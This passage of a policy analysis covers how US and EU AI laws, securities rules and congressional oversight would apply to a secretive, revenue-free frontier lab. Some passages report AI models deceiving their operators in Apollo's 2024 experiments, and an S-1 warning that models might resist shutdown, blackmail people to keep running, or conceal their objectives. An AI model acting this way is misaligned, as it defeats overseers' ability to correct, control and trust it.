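In this example, a California company has raised $7 billion, and neither it nor any affiliate has revenue. It trains one model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then a separate model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It releases neither model, except in the row that assumes a European release.

| Text | First run: 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Second run: 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Not covered | Frontier developer, but not large |
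| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not covered | Frontier developer, but not large, and only with a link to New York |
| RAISE Act, original test | Not covered | Large developer, with the same link |
| SB 3444, bill | Probably not covered; compute cost $57–94 million | Covered |
| EU AI Act, model unreleased | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU AI Act, model released in the EU | Covered, with extra duties presumed | Covered, with extra duties presumed |
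| S. 2938, bill | Not covered | Covered once it takes steps to start the run, if the model is for use in commerce |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bill | Covered; the pause would forbid the run | Covered; the pause would forbid the run |

The company has no duties under any AI statute in force for the first run unless it releases the model in Europe. The second run makes it a frontier developer in California, the lighter of the two tiers. The $7 billion the company has raised makes no difference in any row, because none of the texts uses money raised as a test. The cost range for SB 3444 uses the H100 rental prices given earlier, and at the top of that range the first run would come within $6 million of the limit.

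The first column could change if the company planned from the outset to keep training the first model until it passed 10^26 FLOP. California could then treat the company as a frontier developer from the first day. Investigators would need the company's internal plans to prove this intention.

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate) would clearly cover both runs. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and that the secretary of a new AI department would adjust it every year. Until that department had staff and rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system.

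### Legal definitions of superintelligence

The two federal bills also define superintelligence itself, for different purposes. In S. 2938, the definition describes something the Department of Energy would study and plan for, and it covers no company, so vague wording would do limited harm. In the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the definition describes something nobody would be allowed to build, and a person who breaks certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

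To meet the definition in S. 2938, a system must be able to work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives and match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks". It must also have the potential to change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control. A system that outperformed people at everything but could not alter itself would fall outside the definition, unless someone could easily modify it to do so.

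An AI meets the Sanders-Casar definition if it satisfies either of two conditions, and the first changed during September. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" people's across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

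The introduced bill's definition is narrower than the summary's in two ways. It excludes a system that only equals people in every field, which the summary's definition would have covered. It also excludes a system that beats people in 30 fields out of 100, although 30 fields might well be a "broad range". Products on sale are therefore less likely to fall under the bill than under the summary. The change may simply have removed an inconsistency, because on 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders's office also issued a press release about systems that "surpass human intelligence".

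The second condition covers a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. The summary had also mentioned "undermining" the government, which could have covered political propaganda. Because either condition is enough, a system with narrow but extremely dangerous skills could count as superintelligence even if it was worse than people at most work.

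A court would struggle to apply the first condition. Suppose a model beats the average adult in 95 fields out of 100, the average professional in 60 and the best specialist in 20. It exceeds human performance in most domains by the first two comparisons but not by the third. The sponsors' definition does not specify which comparison to use, which fields count, or whether the model may use tools or make many attempts. Judges can settle such questions with expert witnesses in a civil case. But in a criminal case, the American constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts strike down statutes that are too vague. The Standard reports that the prison terms apply to reckless breaches. That would help prosecutors defend the law, because they would have to show that the defendant ignored a known risk.

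A laboratory can measure a model only once it exists, and by then the developer may already have broken the ban on development. Nobody can safely test directly whether a system could disempower humanity, so the laboratory would have to test for related skills, such as hacking or evading a shutdown.

The bill helps somewhat by naming "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Accounts differ on their legal effect. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them, while Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) calls self-modification a warning sign. If the characteristics do trigger a ban, it could be broad. Several commercial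 models deceived their operators in Apollo's 2024 experiments. A model that keeps changing its weights during use, as SSI's is rumoured to do, might also count as modifying its own functions, even if it were only learning a customer's vocabulary.

Detailed rules would make these definitions easier to use. A new department could specify the tests, the human comparison group and the passing scores, then revise them as models improve. Congress would be letting an agency decide much of what counts as a serious crime, but a laboratory could at least check in advance whether the law covers its project.

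Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A federal document that uses "super intelligence" may now refer to any AI, so officials need to go by the definition in each statute.

### How thresholds age

A compute threshold loses accuracy as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the amount needed after t years is:

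FLOP after t years = initial FLOP ÷ r^t

Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. Their range of uncertainty was wide. A sixfold yearly fall is included below as a faster case.

| Years after a capability first needs 10^26 FLOP | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
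|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years at the slower rate, a company could match today's 10^26 models with about a ninth of the computation. At $2 a chip-hour, the training run would cost about $15 million, or about $4 million at the faster rate. The computation needed to match those models would fall below the ban bill's 10^25 line after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

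Thresholds can also become too broad. Cheaper chips and larger budgets let more companies pass 10^26 FLOP, including some whose models are ordinary by then, so a law written for a handful of laboratories could end up covering dozens. Kumar and Manning projected in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. If legislators fear a particular ability, such as help with designing a weapon, the threshold has to fall as smaller training runs become able to produce that ability. If they want to watch the most advanced models because nobody knows what those models can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

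The laws and bills differ in how easily officials can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. California's Department of Technology is to recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve by joint resolution. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a two-year delay in Congress would leave the threshold nine times too high for that capability.

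### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that the law should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful AI rather than on individual models. They suggest using spending on AI research and development to decide which companies the law covers. One of their reasons is that a model's training compute has become a worse guide to its abilities, because developers now get large gains from methods used after the main training run. Another is that many of the dangers arise from how a company behaves, such as how it protects its secrets and what it does with unreleased models.

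Their approach suits SSI in some respects. If a law covered the company, officials would not need to identify where a training run ended, which would be useful if SSI's model kept learning. They also would not have to decide again whether the law applied for every new version. If Congress set the threshold at $1 billion of AI research spending a year, SSI would probably be covered after its planned tenfold expansion, even if it sold nothing.

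A $1 billion spending threshold could miss a small company that finds an efficient method and builds something dangerous for far less. Flapping Airplanes, for example, would probably fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately exempt small developers because they think the largest ones are likely to pose the greatest risks. That is reasonable while capability depends on huge budgets, but not if Sutskever is right that new ideas now matter more.

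Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model, and a rule that applies only to the company doesn't cover the people using it. Splitting a project among several companies can also hide its total spending. Three laboratories with the same investors could each stay below the spending limit while sharing their results, and an affiliate rule based on control might not count their spending together.

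California and New York combine a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company. A company owes the full duties only if it meets both, so the laws miss laboratories that fall below either one. A law that covered companies meeting any one of several thresholds would miss fewer, but it would also cover more companies that don't need the scrutiny. For SSI, the most useful addition would be a spending threshold as an alternative to the revenue one, since the company's spending is large and its revenue is apparently zero.

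### The gap left by internal deployment

Some laws cover a company but have their main effects only when it releases a model. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". New York's definition excludes sharing a model with an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A laboratory could therefore use thousands of copies of a model for its own research for months without deploying it in the legal sense.

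The state laws partly address this. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so harm from a model inside the company can qualify. But California's planning duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers. The company in the example would escape them after its second run because it has no revenue, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

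At OpenAI or Anthropic, the gap usually lasts from the end of training until release, but at SSI it could last for the whole project. The gap matters most if a laboratory uses each model to help build the next, because the systems could then improve several times before any duty tied to release took effect.

The EU exemption has a similar result but comes with a condition. Under a recital to the AI Act, a company's own model need not count as placed on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that sells software in Europe might fail that condition if its unreleased model wrote much of the code. SSI, which sells nothing, would find it easier to meet.

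The Sanders-Casar bill would require plans before development and approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. It would also have a new department monitor systems throughout their life, but the department's rules would determine how closely it monitored internal use.

A legislature could instead apply the law to certain internal uses of a model, such as giving it unsupervised access to the internet or letting it run AI research for more than 30 days. Developers would object that they constantly use unfinished models, and that a broad rule would cover routine debugging. Covering only uses above a set duration or scale would answer most of that objection. Enforcement would be harder, because outsiders can see a product launch but not a model running in a company's own data centre. Officials would have to rely on company records, staff reports or inspectors with a right of entry.

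## Tracing the money behind a private project

A laboratory that falls outside most AI statutes must still follow the ordinary rules on raising money. Those rules exist to protect investors, competition and national security, so they are a more reliable guide to how much a project has raised than to what it promised in return.

### What a private company files when it sells shares

An American company that sells shares must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Start-ups use the exemption for private sales, usually under SEC rules called Regulation D. Within 15 days of the first sale, the company must file a short notice called Form D, which anyone can read for free in the SEC's online database. The form names the executive officers and directors and gives the date of the first sale, the amount offered, the amount sold and the number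 of investors. It does not name the investors, give the share price or describe the rights attached to the shares. The company may also decline to disclose its revenue.

Some companies never file a Form D. A company that misses the filing deadline keeps its exemption from registration, and it can avoid the form altogether by relying directly on the Securities Act, which exempts any sale that is not a public offering. An official who finds no Form D therefore cannot conclude that a laboratory has raised no money.

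Regular public accounts come much later. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires them once a company has more than $10 million in assets and either at least 2,000 holders of one class of shares or at least 500 holders who are not accredited investors (broadly, people above an income or wealth threshold). Employees who received their shares as pay do not count, and a fund normally counts as one holder, however many investors it has. SSI has reportedly raised $7 billion, 700 times the asset threshold, but a company with about 50 employees and a small group of professional investors could raise ten times as much without reaching either shareholder threshold.

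British private companies disclose more. They publish annual accounts and the names of their shareholders on a public register, Companies House, and report new shares there within a month. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to tell the Treasury, though not the public, who controlled them or owned at least 25 per cent. The Act's exemption for larger businesses applied only to those with more than $5 million in revenue, so SSI would probably have had to report. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

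### Mergers, foreign investors and charities

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to a large share purchase to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The basic threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026. An investor need not file if it buys no more than 10 per cent of the votes and intends to stay passive, and non-voting shares do not count. The agencies keep the filing confidential, but a congressional committee can obtain it.

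These exemptions matter in practice. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites an earlier study of 616 transactions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft completed over nearly a decade without having to notify anyone, including 94 above the size threshold. Large technology companies have also hired a start-up's leading staff and licensed its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined that deal and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and closed all three cases.

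The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business, whatever the price. It can also review a smaller stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gains a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to unpublished technical information. Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the deal involves certain export-controlled technology. They must also file if a foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of an investor that is acquiring at least 25 per cent of the votes in a company with sensitive technology. CFIUS does not publish the filings. Britain requires notice before an investor takes more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI.

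State attorneys general supervise charities, including any that control an AI company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, after obtaining commitments on safety and governance. Charities also publish annual tax returns that list their directors and their pay. This supervision would not cover SSI, which has no known charitable parent. Being a public benefit corporation does not bring Anthropic under it either, because that is a type of for-profit company, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests.

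### Following a $5 billion investment

Suppose SSI sold Nvidia $5 billion of new voting shares on 27 July 2026, the day the companies announced their partnership. The companies have not confirmed the amount or the type of shares.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Form D | Yes, by 11 August, if SSI used Regulation D | Amount sold, date, officers, directors, number of investors |
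| Section 12(g) | No, too few shareholders | Nothing |
| Merger notification | Probably, unless Nvidia's stake is small and passive | Nothing, unless the agencies end the waiting period early |
| CFIUS | No, because Nvidia is American | Nothing |
| Charity supervision | No known charity involved | Nothing |
| Nvidia's reports to its shareholders | Yes | Nvidia's total private investments, and SSI's share only if Nvidia considers it important enough |

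Whether the exemption for small passive stakes applies depends on SSI's valuation after the purchase, which nobody has published. A $5 billion stake is 10 per cent or less of the company only if SSI is then worth at least $50 billion. Even then, the FTC might doubt that a supplier with a long-term partnership is a passive investor.

Most venture-backed companies incorporate in Delaware, where they must file an amended charter before they issue a new class of preferred shares. Anyone can buy a copy of the charter, which usually gives the original price of each class, its voting rights and any decisions that its holders can veto. In a hypothetical example, a charter creates 100 million new preferred shares at $50 each and authorises 800 million ordinary shares, enough to convert every other class into ordinary shares. Selling all the new shares would raise $5 billion and value the whole company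 at no more than $40 billion. An investor who bought them all would own at least 12.5 per cent of the company. If SSI is a Delaware company, officials may be able to estimate Nvidia's stake this way.

The terms most relevant to superintelligence would still remain hidden, because companies put them in private contracts. Such a contract might require SSI to buy a set number of chips by a set date, or to let Nvidia see its research. SSI might also receive the money in stages, as its model reaches agreed test scores. A regulator could learn from these milestones what SSI expects to achieve and when, but SSI does not have to disclose them in any public filing. CFIUS treats access to technical information as a reason for review only when the investor is foreign. Nvidia said it had obtained such access to SSI's research, but no comparable rule applies to it as an American supplier.

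### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

A regulator can demand private contracts if the law gives it that power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions even when it does not suspect them of an offence. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to study three partnerships, sending orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by the end of the study, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

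The FTC ordered the companies to provide their agreements and any documents explaining why they had made them. It also sought information on governance rights, decisions about new products, the topics of regular meetings, competition for chips and staff, and anything the companies had told other governments. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC published its staff's report in January 2025.

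According to the FTC, the cloud companies received significant equity and a share of the developers' revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, exclusive or preferential terms, and potential influence through board seats. The developers agreed to spend a large portion of the investment on their investor's cloud services. Some agreements restricted the developers' use of other cloud companies.

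The investors also learned a great deal about the developers' technology and finances. When the FTC released the report, it quoted one cloud company describing this as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". This suggests that a secretive laboratory's suppliers are worth questioning too, because they know how much hardware they have promised it and when they will deliver it.

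To protect trade secrets, staff combined or anonymised the companies' answers in the published report, so readers often cannot tell which investor held which right. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned against applying their findings to other partnerships. The study took a year, during which Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. It did not cover Nvidia or any laboratory without a product.

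Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented in part from the FTC's report, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). President Trump made Ferguson chairman three days later. The law firm Troutman (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain because the new administration's emphasis on AI innovation appeared to be changing the FTC's priorities.

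The FTC still has this legal power and could put the same questions to SSI and Nvidia without a new statute. It can move fastest if it questions fewer than ten companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to send identical questions to ten or more recipients must first go through a White House review with public comment periods, which can take months.

### When a supplier funds its own customer

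FTC staff called the cloud commitments "circular spending" because some of the investor's money returns to it as revenue. Nvidia's investment in SSI could work the same way. Suppose SSI spends $4 billion of the $5 billion on Nvidia systems that cost Nvidia $1 billion to make. Nvidia would record $4 billion in sales and $3 billion in gross profit, a margin of 75 per cent, which is close to what it has reported in recent years. Its net outlay for shares priced at $5 billion would be $2 billion before tax, so it would lose much less than the announcement suggested if SSI failed.

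That calculation assumes that Nvidia would not have sold the systems to anyone else. While chips are scarce, another customer would have paid the same $4 billion, so investing in SSI costs Nvidia about $5 billion. Circular finance is more worrying when demand is weak, because the supplier can then support its own sales by lending to its customers or investing in them. An official deciding how much weight to give Nvidia's endorsement of SSI should therefore ask whether Nvidia had a waiting list for Vera Rubin when it signed the deal.

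Supplier finance also benefits a new laboratory by giving it hardware it could not otherwise afford and letting it avoid depending on Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which build competing models. It makes SSI's planned tenfold increase in computing power possible.

Anthropic's finances show the same pattern at a much larger scale. It raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026 and another $26 billion in a private sale led by its main hardware and data-centre suppliers, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD took part. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Amazon owned nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google around 13 per cent. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

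Such contracts make the developer's costs much more certain than its income. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes billions for computing while its customers can leave at any time. SSI has no customers and can pay for its chips only with money from investors. If Nvidia is both its main supplier and its main investor, a decision by Nvidia to stop investing could end the project. Nvidia might then demand SSI's technology in return for further support. Officials who know about this dependence in advance can plan for what happens to unreleased models if the company fails.

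### What registration statements reveal

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes audited accounts and lists the main owners, important contracts and risks to investors. The company can first submit a confidential draft to the SEC, but must publish it at least 15 days before starting to present the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

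Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026 and published the statement on 26 October, so the SEC had the document almost five months before the public. Trading began 24 days after publication. OpenAI has also submitted a confidential draft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but no public version had appeared by early December. In *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, Ryan expects OpenAI to list its shares in 2027.

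The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives information about control that Form D does not. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. A separate class of non-voting shares belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". A laboratory could raise money from a supplier by issuing similar shares without a merger notification, because only voting shares count towards the notification threshold.

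Even in this statement, Anthropic redacted the total of its computing commitments, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Reuters reported a figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, taken from an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, but the two figures cover different periods and kinds of contract. Readers also need some accounting knowledge to interpret what is disclosed. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of financial instruments, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company's cash flow was positive.

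A company's contract sometimes appears in another company's filings. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that a reported computing contract worth $1.25 billion a month first appeared in SpaceX's documents. Anyone tracing SSI's money should therefore read Nvidia's and Alphabet's reports as well as anything SSI files.

The risk section takes up 93 of the statement's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges a risk to humanity's existence and warns that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to keep running. Anthropic also expects that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or fix. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include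 human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned with its intentions, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. Nolan also reports that Anthropic doubts the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Mowshowitz thinks the statement plays down the danger, because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, while its business plan relies on AI that improves AI. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 per cent.

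A prospectus is still better evidence than an interview, because a company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in it, even if the mistake was honest. But the law requires the company to disclose what could reduce the value of its shares, not how much danger it creates for everyone else. Regulators can use the statement as an admission that Anthropic considers these dangers possible, but they can't learn from it how likely the dangers are or whether Anthropic's precautions work.

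### Exaggerated claims and fraud law

Under the main securities-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, the SEC must show that someone knowingly or recklessly made an untrue or misleading statement of an important fact in connection with a sale of shares. For some claims against a seller of shares, negligence is enough. Investors who sue must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

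The successful AI cases have concerned what a product could already do. Presto Automation, which supplied drive-through ordering systems to restaurants, settled with the SEC in January 2025. The SEC found that Presto had told investors its AI eliminated the need for human order-taking, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto had also not disclosed that its early systems ran on another company's speech technology. It paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought similar charges against the founder of a private company, the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines completed purchases that he had attributed to AI.

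Investigators could check both claims by counting orders. With a forecast of superintelligence, they would have nothing to count until the forecast date had passed, and even a wrong forecast may have been honest. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court identified three ways a statement of opinion in a registration statement can mislead. The speaker may not believe it, it may contain a false statement of fact, or it may leave out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to other securities claims.

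SSI's announcement, quoted by Dina, says that the company's research is "worth scaling". That is an opinion, so a court would need evidence such as an internal message in which the founders called the results worthless. The announcement's forecast of ten times as much computing within 12 months is easier to test, because it implies that SSI had a realistic plan to obtain the hardware. If SSI told investors that a model had reached a particular score when its records showed otherwise, the case would be straightforward.

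A 1995 act of Congress protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings. It does not cover SSI, which files no public reports, or statements made in an initial public offering. But courts have a similar rule, which would probably protect a laboratory that warned its investors they could lose everything.

There may also be nobody to complain. SSI's shareholders are professional investors, and Nvidia examined the research before it invested. Shareholders may prefer to stay silent to protect the value of their shares. Fraud law also does little about a laboratory that is closer to success than it admits, unless its silence misleads someone buying or selling its shares.

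### Proposals to require more disclosure

No widely reported bill from 2025 or 2026 would make private AI developers disclose their investors, compute contracts and safety spending together. New York's amended RAISE Act comes closest on ownership. It requires large frontier developers to include information about their owners in a statement filed with a new state office, but its $500 million revenue test exempts SSI. The entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 would also require some disclosure, because a regulator would need to see developers' research spending to apply a test based on it.

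Older proposals for private companies in general would go further. In 2022 Senator Jack Reed proposed requiring regular public reports from some private companies, including those valued at more than about $700 million. SSI's last reported valuation is more than 45 times that amount. The SEC could also expand Form D without waiting for Congress. It proposed to do so in 2013, including a final notice once an offering ended, but never adopted the change. It could add lines for the names of the largest investors, any payment in chips or computing time, and any promise to buy from an investor.

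Compute contracts would be the most useful disclosure for overseeing a speculative project. They show how much hardware a laboratory will receive and when, so officials could prepare for a large training run before it started. Investor names and rights would show who can change the laboratory's plans and whether apparently separate projects answer to the same people.

Safety spending is less informative because companies can choose what to call safety. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year, including $50 million on studying dangerous behaviour and $250 million on training its model to follow instructions. It could report spending either 5 or 30 per cent of its budget on safety without changing any of its work. A regulator would need a common definition and an auditor before the figures were of much use. Even then, a company that found a cheaper way to test its models would look less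 careful.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. A published contract could show competitors how fast a laboratory is growing and what it pays, and the location of its data centres would help thieves and foreign intelligence services. Combining the figures, as the FTC did, offers little protection when only a few laboratories file, since readers could guess which one had received the largest order. Some investors might also move their money to a country that requires less disclosure.

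A confidential report to one agency, with only the amount raised and the main investors made public, would avoid most of these problems. It would take little work to prepare, because any company that has closed a $5 billion investment already has a list of shareholders and a signed contract. The report would burden small start-ups more, relative to their size, so the duty could begin once a company has raised $1 billion or has contracted for enough computing to pass 10^26 FLOP. The agency would need strong security and staff who can read chip contracts. Until an agency can require such reports, officials will learn the details of SSI's agreement with Nvidia only if the companies volunteer them or someone with legal authority demands them.

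## Investigating a company through Congress

A congressional committee can demand SSI's agreement with Nvidia from either company. It doesn't need a new statute or any suspicion of an offence to do so. Most inquiries begin with a letter, though, and many never get further.

### Choosing a committee

A committee may investigate only subjects its chamber has assigned to it. The Senate Banking Committee handles securities and export controls, so it could ask about SSI's share sales and any Nvidia systems SSI sends to its Tel Aviv office. The commerce committees in both chambers cover consumer protection. The House Oversight Committee and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can look into almost anything, which makes them safer choices for investigating a company that sells no products.

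The majority party controls these powers, so a member of the minority can write to a company but cannot issue a subpoena alone. When Democrats take over in January 2027, Senator Josh Hawley will lose the subcommittee chair from which he is investigating OpenAI, and Elizabeth Warren is on track to chair the Banking Committee, according to Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling*. House subpoenas also expire with each Congress, so the new House chairs will have to reissue any they want to keep.

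### The steps of an inquiry

The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) is a guide to these powers from the Congressional Research Service, the research office that advises Congress. A full inquiry usually has eight steps.

| Step | Who can authorise it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Request to preserve records | Any member, but usually the chair | None by itself |
| Written questions | Any member | Voluntary |
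| Staff interview | Chair | Voluntary |
| Hearing | Chair, with a week's notice | Voluntary unless the committee subpoenas the witness |
| Subpoena | Committee majority, or the chair if the rules allow | Binding |
| Deposition | House chairs; some Senate committees | Binding with a subpoena |
| Contempt | Committee, then the full chamber | Prosecution or a lawsuit |
| Report | Committee majority | None, but it can support a bill or a referral to prosecutors |

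A committee should ask a company early on to preserve its records, because companies routinely delete logs. The request is not an order, but anyone who receives it and then destroys documents to obstruct the inquiry risks up to five years in prison. At the Nvidia hearing in December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that the company keep every relevant record, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

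Written questions take little effort to send and often get a partial answer. A false answer to a committee's investigation is a crime even if nobody was under oath. That rule probably does not cover a letter from members acting without a committee's authority, so a company risks less by answering such a letter carelessly.

Staff interviews suit technical subjects better than hearings. Committee staff can spend a day with the engineer who ran a test, whereas a senator at a hearing usually has about five minutes with a chief executive. Hearings are better for getting a company to commit itself in public. A committee can also return to an earlier step, such as demanding documents, after a hearing. Hawley's 2025 inquiry into chatbots and children began in August with a demand to Meta for documents. After a September hearing, he widened it and demanded documents from other technology companies,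 according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

Most Senate committees' rules let the chair, or a member the chair designates, issue subpoenas (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Some of those rules also require the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote.

A deposition is a private interview under oath, usually conducted by staff lawyers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the House first gave its Oversight Committee standing authority to take depositions in 2007 and began extending it to other committees in 2015. Only some Senate committees have this authority. House rules have let committees exclude lawyers who represent anyone other than the witness, which can help an employee who would speak less freely in front of the employer's lawyer.

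### How long enforcement takes

Congress holds witnesses in contempt to make them comply or to punish them for refusing (Garvey, 2017, *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*). Both chambers once arrested witnesses themselves, but neither has done so since 1935.

To have a witness prosecuted for defying a subpoena, the committee and then the full chamber must vote to refer the witness to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. The maximum penalty for an individual is a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. Prosecution is slow and does not necessarily produce the evidence. A House committee subpoenaed Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon in September 2021. A jury convicted him in July 2022, and he went to prison in July 2024. The committee had closed 18 months earlier without his testimony.

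The Senate can also sue the witness under a 1978 law, using its own lawyers. If the witness ignores the resulting court order, a judge can impose penalties until they comply. In October 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue him in March 2016. In August, ten months after the subpoena, a court ordered him to comply, and the subcommittee published its report in January 2017. At that pace, a subpoena to SSI in February 2027 would lead to a court order in December, five months after SSI's tenfold expansion is due.

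The House has no equivalent statute, but it can vote to sue. Garvey (2019) describes several ways to speed up enforcement against federal officials, including faster court schedules and an independent office to prosecute contempt. Faster schedules would also help in cases against companies.

### What the Supreme Court allows

Three Supreme Court cases set most of the limits on congressional investigations. *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) arose from a Senate inquiry into a former attorney general, whose brother, a banker, ignored two subpoenas. The Court held that Congress can compel testimony because it needs information to write laws. Congress must be able to legislate on the subject, and courts generally presume that a committee has a legislative purpose. An inquiry into SSI would easily meet this test, since members have already introduced bills to license or ban work like SSI's.

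In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the contempt conviction of John Watkins, a labour organiser who told the House Committee on Un-American Activities about himself but would not name people who had left the Communist Party. The Court ruled for Watkins because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. It added that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". An SSI engineer could therefore ask a committee to explain why a question is relevant before deciding whether to answer.

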